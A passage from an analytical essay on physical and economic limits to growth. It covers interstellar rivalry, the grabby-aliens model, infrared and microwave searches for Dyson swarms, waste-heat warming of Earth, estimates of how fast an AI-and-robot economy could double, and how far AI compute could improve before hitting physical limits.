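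Stone instead expects values to drift apart, producing separate powers. Distance would help these powers survive. An attacker 100 light-years away sees its target as it was a century ago and, after a strike lands, must wait another century to learn whether it worked. The defender can use nearby energy and materials to repair the damage. This advantage takes time to build, so a colony only a few years old might be easy to conquer.

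Independent star systems could also endanger one another. Stone lists disasters that could spread from one system to all the others, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would expand at the speed of light. If one system in a million caused such a disaster, a galaxy with a billion settled systems would have about a thousand. Several of the listed disasters may be physically impossible, but the argument holds if even one is possible. This is a reason to agree on rules before launch, as Sandberg also recommends, because nobody can impose them afterwards.

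Light delay makes close supervision impractical even between neighbouring stars. Settlements may instead share values or become separate powers, depending on how faithfully a civilization can copy values over very long periods and whether its founders want descendants who can't change their minds.

### Whether an early lead could become permanent

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the country that leads in AI could become dominant without attacking anyone. Once AI systems and robots can do all the work, an economy can use its output to make more workers, so a larger economy may grow faster. The essay illustrates this with the formula

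Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose one economy starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%. By the time the leader has grown 100-fold, the follower has not quite tripled, and the leader produces 98% of the total. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the shares would still be 60% and 40%.

The essay then considers several objections to the argument. A country with less than half of world output would lose to the others if they traded among themselves. The United States has about a quarter, though Britain's rise during the industrial revolution suggests that a leader in AI could pass one half. No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce output at first, perhaps to a third, though fast growth might soon make up for the loss.

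Copying is a more serious obstacle, because followers can adopt inventions without repeating the research. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside any one country, and AI companies would have strong reasons to sell their services to those factories, which would then make the new robots. The essay concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. According to the essay, this would most likely happen through a coalition that extended today's export controls on AI chips.

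This would be even harder for a single company. If it acquired $1 trillion of machinery and kept a monopoly on advanced AI for nine months, it would have to double that machinery every month to exceed the rest of the world's $400 trillion.

Space could make a temporary lead permanent. When technology approaches its physical limits, the leader's growth slows and followers catch up. But if a country with 90% of the world economy claimed 90% of the Sun's energy when collecting it in space became possible, the others could never catch up by copying its inventions. A country with 60% of the economy might be able to take more than 60% of the sunlight through shading or a head start, but the essay leaves this open. *Could space debris block access to outer space* examines whether a country could keep others on the ground by filling orbits with debris, but its author came to think this a much smaller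 strategic issue than expected.

Claims to other stars might last even longer. *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever receives them first can keep them indefinitely. A first-come-first-served rule would favor those with the most power at the time, and an auction would favor the richest. A carefully designed allocation could also make a mistake permanent. Existing law offers little guidance, and Stone notes that asteroid mining and collecting sunlight in space are already legal in some form.

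Countries may feel unable to wait for better rules. In a Forethought interview, the physicist Damon Binder argues that competition makes restraint hard to sustain when a self-copying economy could double roughly every year.

### Grabby aliens

Rivals might also come from elsewhere. Hanson and three colleagues set out the best-known model of this in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). In their model, "loud" or "grabby" civilizations expand, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent new civilizations from arising there.

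The model is meant to explain why humanity appeared so early. If intelligent life requires n very unlikely steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all grows as the nth power of time. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable 100 times as long has a trillion times the chance. Small red stars last for trillions of years, so nearly all civilizations should appear long after ours. Hanson and his colleagues propose that grabby civilizations set a deadline by filling the universe before these latecomers can appear.

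The model has three inputs.

- The number of hard steps comes from the history of life on Earth.
- The rate at which grabby civilizations appear comes from assuming that humanity's date is typical of theirs.
- Their speed comes from the absence of any visible alien regions in the sky. Slow expanders would be visible long before they arrived, so the speed must be a large fraction of the speed of light.

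Hanson and his colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that humanity's descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. Each civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the upper figure is about 1/700 of the 20 billion galaxies it could reach if there were no others.

Such rivals would give humanity little reason to hurry. If two civilizations expand towards each other at the same speed and one starts a year later, their eventual border moves towards it by half the distance that either covers in a year. If they would meet in a billion years, each year of delay loses about 1.5 billionths of the final volume. That is several times the loss from cosmic expansion but still tiny. Hurrying helps mainly against rivals who start from the same planet at about the same time.

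In Sandberg's simpler model of alien competition, the best targets for probes are at about the typical distance between civilizations. Nearby space is likely to be free but contains few galaxies, and distant regions may already have owners. If the typical distance is greater than the limit that cosmic expansion sets on travel, other civilizations make no difference.

The main objection to the grabby aliens model is that humanity may not be unusually early, which would remove the puzzle the model starts from. If planets around small red stars are rarely habitable, perhaps because of flares, and there were few hard steps, no deadline is needed to explain humanity's timing. The model's second input is also questionable, because humanity has not become grabby and may never do so. The model is also hard to test by observation, since it already uses the empty sky as an input.

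### Telescope searches for large energy users

Astronomers can search for a star-powered civilization's waste heat without knowing its goals. One of the largest searches, Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technology, examined about 100,000 galaxies in data from NASA's infrared satellite WISE. It found none in which warm Dyson swarms had captured 85% of the starlight, though it set weaker limits on the capture of a half or a quarter.

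Lacki looked for colder structures, such as a galaxy filled with artificial dust, made of tiny antennas, that absorbs all the starlight and re-emits it at just above the temperature of the cosmic microwave background. This "blackbox" would be a bright source of microwaves. He checked the catalogue of compact sources from the Planck satellite, which mapped the microwave background, and found none with the right spectrum. The search would have detected a shrouded galaxy like the Milky Way out to about 2.3 billion light-years, a volume that contains about three million galaxies. It would have detected shrouded clusters of galaxies much farther away.

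If none of three million galaxies is a blackbox, the true proportion is probably below one in a million. Lacki goes further and concludes that galaxy-wide civilizations essentially do not exist in the observable universe, which is a large extrapolation from a sample of fewer than one in 100,000 of its galaxies.

Searches of individual stars can detect smaller users. Project Hephaistos combined Gaia, 2MASS and WISE survey measurements of five million stars, and in 2024 it reported seven candidates, all small red stars with more infrared light than expected. Later that year, another team found radio sources close to three of them, which suggests that distant galaxies lie behind those stars. According to Garrett, radio and infrared observations from 2024 to 2026 suggest that dusty background galaxies have contaminated the measurements of many candidates. This weakens the case for swarms around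 those stars but doesn't rule them out.

Most searches of stars have looked for structures at about 100 to 600 K, so they would miss the cold haloes that Garrett describes. Cold haloes can still be bright at radio frequencies because their radiators are so large. At 345 GHz, a halo at 10 K would be 14 times brighter than one at 30 K with the same power. Garrett argues that astronomers could in principle reuse data from DEBRIS, DUNES and SONS, three surveys for cold dust around nearby stars, to detect about 10^20 W of artificial heat. That is five million times humanity's power use but less than a millionth of the Sun's output. Natural dust also glows at these temperatures, so astronomers would need other evidence to distinguish it from artificial structures.

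A null result from such searches puts an upper limit on the number of civilizations that capture a large share of a star's or galaxy's light, within the temperatures and distances covered. It provides little evidence about civilizations that use less energy, including those that compute reversibly or are waiting for a colder universe. Hanson's racing colonists would leave most starlight uncaptured, and AIs with little use for extra resources might never leave home.

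Light from a civilization a billion light-years away takes a billion years to arrive, and colonists who left with that light at 99% of its speed would arrive only about ten million years later. Observers in most places could therefore see such a civilization for only a short time before it reached them, so an empty sky is weak evidence against civilizations that expand very fast.

*The Search for Technosignatures* calculates that a civilization travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 used this kind of reasoning to argue that the absence of visitors means humanity is alone. The review rejects their conclusion because people have barely begun to search the solar system for probes or other traces of a visit.

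## How soon growth could meet the limits

Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 W, and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 W. Power use would have to double about 44 times to close that gap. If it grows by a share g every year, the time it takes to grow by a factor F is

t = ln F / ln(1 + g)

The table gives the years from today for four levels of power and three rates of growth.

| Level | Power | Doublings | 1% a year | 2.3% a year | Doubling every year |
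|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^15 W | 6 | 410 | 180 | 6 |
| Enough waste heat to warm the Earth by 6 K | 1.0 × 10^16 W | 9 | 630 | 280 | 9 |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 W | 13 | 910 | 400 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 W | 44 | 3,070 | 1,340 | 44 |

Kardashev assumed growth of 1% a year and calculated that Type II was about 3,200 years away. The 2.3% rate comes from *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post by the physicist Tom Murphy on the blog Do the Math. Energy use in the United States had grown by 2.9% a year since 1650, and Murphy lowered the rate to 2.3% because that gives a convenient tenfold rise every century.

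Because F is inside a logarithm, the size of a limit has little effect on when growth reaches it. A limit ten times higher adds only 3.3 doublings, which take 100 years at 2.3% growth and a little over three years at one doubling a year. The growth rate matters far more, and past data do not determine what it will be. In *Kardashev's Conundrum*, Gurovich (2026) fitted curves to world energy use between 1965 and 2024, when it rose from 5 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^13 W. Exponential growth of 2% a year fits well, but so does a straight line that adds 2.4 × 10^11 W each year. Humanity would reach the Sun's output in about 1,500 years on the exponential curve, but would take 1.6 × 10^15 years on the straight line, about 100,000 times the age of the universe.

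Gurovich concludes that civilizations are unlikely ever to build Dyson spheres. This conclusion is too strong, because sixty years of data from a human-staffed economy are weak evidence about an economy staffed by machines.

### Waste heat on Earth

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can shed it only by radiating more. A planet's radiation rises as the fourth power of its temperature, so 1% more heat requires a temperature about 0.25% higher. The Earth's average is 288 K, and 0.25% of that is 0.7 K. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the general formula, which amounts to

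ΔT = 288 K × [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1]

where q is human energy use divided by absorbed sunlight. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 W, so q is now 0.016% and the warming is about 0.01 K. Waste heat today adds 0.04 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases people have released add 2.7.

Six more doublings would bring q to 1% and the warming to 0.7 K. After nine doublings, the warming would be about 6 K. Balbi and Lingam use this as a threshold because ecological models suggest that such a rise, if fast, could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. After ten doublings, the warming would be about 12 K, and heat stress could make large regions uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. After twelve, it would be around 42 K, enough for the planet to start losing its water.

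These temperatures are probably too low, because the formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere that would add to the warming. Balbi and Lingam tested it against a climate simulation of waste heat in the United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 K and the simulation 0.44 to 0.54 K.

More efficient computers do not raise this limit, because every joule they use still becomes heat. Solar power can help, because the Earth would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, perfectly black panels that turned all their light into useful power would add only 30% as much heat as the same amount of nuclear or fossil energy. But panels that converted 30% of the light would need more than three times the area, and absorbing the extra sunlight would cancel the advantage. Clouds do much of the Earth's reflecting, so panels on dark ground would add less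 heat than the formula gives. Land would run short at about the same point. By Murphy's figures, covering all the world's land with 20% efficient panels would supply about 7 × 10^15 W, between eight and nine doublings from today.

A swarm of computers orbiting the Sun avoids the problem, since its heat goes straight into space. Any power it beamed to the ground would still warm the Earth.

### If computing keeps taking more power

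Data centres drew 47 gigawatts in 2024, about 1/400 of humanity's total power use. Running today's AI hardware at its full 10^22 FLOP/s would take around 10 gigawatts at Sharma's working efficiency. About sixty of NVIDIA's 100-megawatt sites would reach the same 10^22 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate that if this demand kept growing at its recent rate of 15% a year, waste heat would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. Demand would equal the Sun's output in about 200 years. They call collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step". Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin.

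Both dates come from applying the 15% rate to all the energy humanity uses. But 15% is the growth rate of data-centre electricity, which was only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith label that share "AI", though it appears to cover data centres of every kind. At 15% a year, data centres would take 40 years to reach humanity's present power use, so the dates should be about 107 and 244 years away. Even so, data centres alone would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in the early 2090s.

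Exponential growth can quickly use up even a huge supply of fuel. By one estimate, fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release 1.6 × 10^31 J, enough for 25 billion years at today's energy use. If energy use grew 15% a year, the deuterium would last 147 years, and the planet would overheat long before it ran out.

Nachtrieb and Smith also calculate when the speed of light would end exponential growth among the stars. If a civilization's power is proportional to the volume it occupies, growth at a rate r requires its radius X to grow at rX/3, which reaches the speed of light c when X = 3c/r. Once the civilization reaches this radius, its power can grow only as the cube of time. The radius is 20 light-years at 15% growth. At one doubling a year it is 4.3 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest star, so yearly doubling could fill the solar system but not continue among the stars.

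The astronomers Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams, with two colleagues, made a similar forecast five years earlier. According to Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021), they estimated that artificial computing used a fraction 2 × 10^-7 of the sunlight reaching the Earth and would need all of it in roughly a century. That implies a doubling every four and a half years, almost exactly the rate Nachtrieb and Smith use. Laughlin and Adams warned that the shortage could stop AI from transforming civilization, but it could do so only if the transformation would otherwise take most of a century.

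They saw two alternatives to reversible computing, according to Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021): the economy could stop depending on ever more computing, or it could stop growing exponentially. Laughlin has since shortened his forecast to "within decades" in *reversible*, a post on his blog, and expects long-term growth to depend on getting reversible computing to work at scale.

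Computing has grown much faster than its power use because hardware has become more efficient. In another post, *Bit operations*, Laughlin finds that supercomputers became about 1,000 times more efficient over twenty years, while the combined speed of the top ten rose by a bit less than 10,000 times. Their power use therefore rose less than tenfold. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, supercomputers would reach the Landauer limit in about fifty years. If efficiency stopped improving and computing kept growing at the same pace, power use would have to grow nearly 10,000-fold every twenty years. Data centres' power use would then rise from its 2024 level to 1% of absorbed sunlight in a little over two decades. It seems more likely that growth in computing would slow, because sustaining it would require so many new power plants.

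### An economy that builds its own workers

Whether anyone could build them that fast depends on how quickly industry can reproduce itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, makes a simple estimate from US manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note has "billion" instead of "trillion.") If all that output could become new factories, the stock of factories would double in about two years. That isn't possible at present because there would be nobody to work in the new ones.

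Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made a much more detailed calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Let x be the list of what 398 industries produce in a year. If nobody consumes anything and every product goes back into production, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

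The matrix A gives the materials and services each industry uses up per dollar of output, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the buildings and machines the industry needs. John von Neumann's method finds the highest growth rate, g, that the whole system can sustain.

For example, suppose an economy has one industry, and each dollar of its yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacements, and requires 80 cents of equipment. If the rest of the output goes into new equipment, the yearly growth rate g satisfies 1 = 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.8g, so g is 0.5. Output doubles every ln 2/g years, or about every 17 months.

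Binder assumes that AI can do all human work but that technology otherwise stays as it is. A $30,000 robot working around the clock would replace $260,000 a year of labour at $30 an hour and pay for itself in about six weeks. On Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain, one eight-chip server could do the thinking of more than a hundred workers, because people work only about 2,000 hours a year. Binder then adds the things that would slow growth, one at a time.

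| Included in the calculation | Doubling time, plants staffed around the clock | Doubling time, plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output goes to consumption | 26 months | 15 months |

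A robot economy would probably fall between the two columns. At its fastest rate of growth, machinery would make up 17% of output, up from about 1% today, and construction would make up nearly 20%.

Getting there would take time, because few robots exist and the machine tools for making more of them are scarce. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if such AI arrived today, electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Over the same few years, robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions.

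Growth could later speed up even without inventions. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets each industry choose its production methods again for a world where labour is cheap and equipment is scarce. Many of the best choices are old methods. A 1947 steel mill, for example, needed more workers but less machinery per tonne of steel than a modern one. Removing offices and other things that only human workers need also speeds up growth. His central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months, but he is much less sure of some of these gains, such as those from cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.

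Forethought's note goes further and describes three stages of growth. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robot factories double roughly once a year at first, although an appendix allows for a doubling time of "a few years". The third is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines might double in days or weeks. The evidence for that speed is that, in good conditions, fruit flies double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This shows that physics allows complex things to copy themselves quickly, but not that machines could build chip factories at that speed.

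### Objections to yearly doubling

Many economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that "weak links", the tasks that machines do not speed up, would limit a growth explosion. An economy with excellent robots but too few people for some essential job would grow only as fast as that job allowed. Trammell and Korinek, however, find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if machines did no research. The disagreement is largely about whether automation would be complete.

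Binder replies that if people had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, because everyone from the other nineteen tasks could move to the remaining one. But twentyfold growth is 4.3 doublings, and waste heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight after six doublings. The economy would therefore run short of workers before it reached any of the limits in the first table, unless somebody automated the last task first.

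Fuel and chips could also slow growth. A fourfold increase in the stock of factories and machines would largely exhaust the world's oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be catastrophic for the climate. Running everything on solar power with batteries would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 18, not counting construction delays. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that chip factories could be the bottleneck because of their long lead times. Binder answered that they are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, though he had not studied them in detail. He later wrote that a tenfold increase in the cost of machine labour would not affect growth significantly, but in his own figures the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18.

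Another reader asked who would want all these products. Binder's tables show how fast an economy could grow if its owners reinvested almost everything, so they don't settle that question. He expects competition to push owners to reinvest that much, since a country that saved everything would, after two years, have twice the output of an initially equal rival that saved only half. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion is possible but revealed very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because the calculation makes it hard to argue that factories can't multiply quickly but doesn't show whether AI will be able to run them or whether people will let it.

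### How much room AI has to improve

AI could also advance without a larger industry. Tom Davidson's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates how much further AI could improve. It measures progress in effective compute, where halving the number of operations a program needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
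|---|---|
| Better software | 10^12 |
| Chips near the Landauer limit | 10^6 |
| More chips, run on power collected on Earth | 10^5 |
| More chips, run on the Sun's whole output | a further 10^9 |

The total possible growth in computation is a factor of 10^23 with power from Earth and 10^32 with the whole Sun's power. Improvements in software and chip design account for a factor of 10^18 in both totals and require no new power stations.

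The software figure is the least certain, and no law of physics sets it. A person learns from about 10^24 FLOP of brain activity in a lifetime, and Davidson projected that training GPT-6 would take 10^29, a gap of five orders of magnitude. He adds four to ten more because brains get poor training data and did not evolve for today's tasks. The chip figure assumes only ten bit erasures per FLOP, but the circuits that Ho and colleagues describe need at least a hundred, so the true gain may be ten to a hundred times smaller.

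The figure for power from Earth is too high if people still live there. It assumes that AI's share of electricity rises a hundredfold and that solar power raises total energy use 3,000-fold. Total use would then be 6 × 10^16 W, about half the sunlight the Earth absorbs and nearly nine times what Murphy's panels could supply from all the world's land. Keeping waste heat to 1% of absorbed sunlight would allow total energy use to rise only 60-fold. AI's power supply could then grow by a factor of about 10^4 on Earth, and the rest of the gain would be available only in space.

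### How long a Dyson swarm would take to develop

Binder's rates describe factories with air, water, roads and rich ores nearby. None of his industries has ever operated on an asteroid, so the rates can't be extended to a Dyson swarm without new technology. In a July 2026 essay for Epoch AI that quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction about fast spacecraft, JS Denain and Anson Ho argue that forecasters have put much effort into estimating how capable AI might become but have rarely estimated how difficult each technology would be to develop.

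They propose precisely defining one technology, stating what the AIs can do and how many there are, and then estimating the time or resources needed. The only public example they know of is Binder's design for a solar power system that abundant robot labour could build and that might double in weeks. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for taking Mercury apart in 31 years comes close, but it assumes the machines are already designed.

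Denain and Ho defend this kind of forecasting with cases where it worked, though they admit that they picked successes. In one, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, four decades before one got there. Denain and Ho also respond to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligent AI would do. They argue that if a billion AIs at the level of human experts could develop a technology in a few years, smarter ones could too, so the estimate still sets an upper limit on how long development would take.

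Development time matters more when growth is fast. A twenty-year delay adds about 1.5% to a path that takes 1,340 years, but almost half to one that takes 44. Some of the work may start soon. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that SpaceX's Starship rocket could make orbital computing practical on a meaningful scale within three to five years, if its development stays on track. But the satellites would be built in factories on Earth, and a swarm that grows exponentially needs factories in space.

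### Which limits could matter this century

Chip efficiency will probably matter whatever the economy does, because conventional chips could reach their ceiling in 15 to 20 years.

The limits set by the wider universe apply to the far future and will not matter by 2100 on any of these paths, even if growth on Earth is very fast. By then, cosmic expansion will have put only about one in 70 million of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and space will not have cooled enough to affect computing. Lloyd's limit on how fast a kilogram of matter can compute is just as remote.

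Power use could reach the Sun's total output this century, but only narrowly. If it began doubling every year in 2040, starting from today's level, it would match the Sun's output in 2084. If it doubled every 18 months, it would do so in 2106. A twenty-year delay to develop space industry would push even the faster path past 2100. A complete swarm this century therefore requires full automation fairly soon, growth near the top of Binder's range, and quick development of machines that nobody has yet designed.

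Estimating when waste heat would become a problem on Earth takes far fewer assumptions. If energy use kept growing at the 2% a year of recent decades, this would happen in the 23rd century. If energy use doubled every year from 2040, waste heat would warm the planet by 0.7 K in 2046 and by 6 K in 2049. Governments would have three years between modest and disastrous warming, so they would need to agree on a limit to energy use before the growth began.
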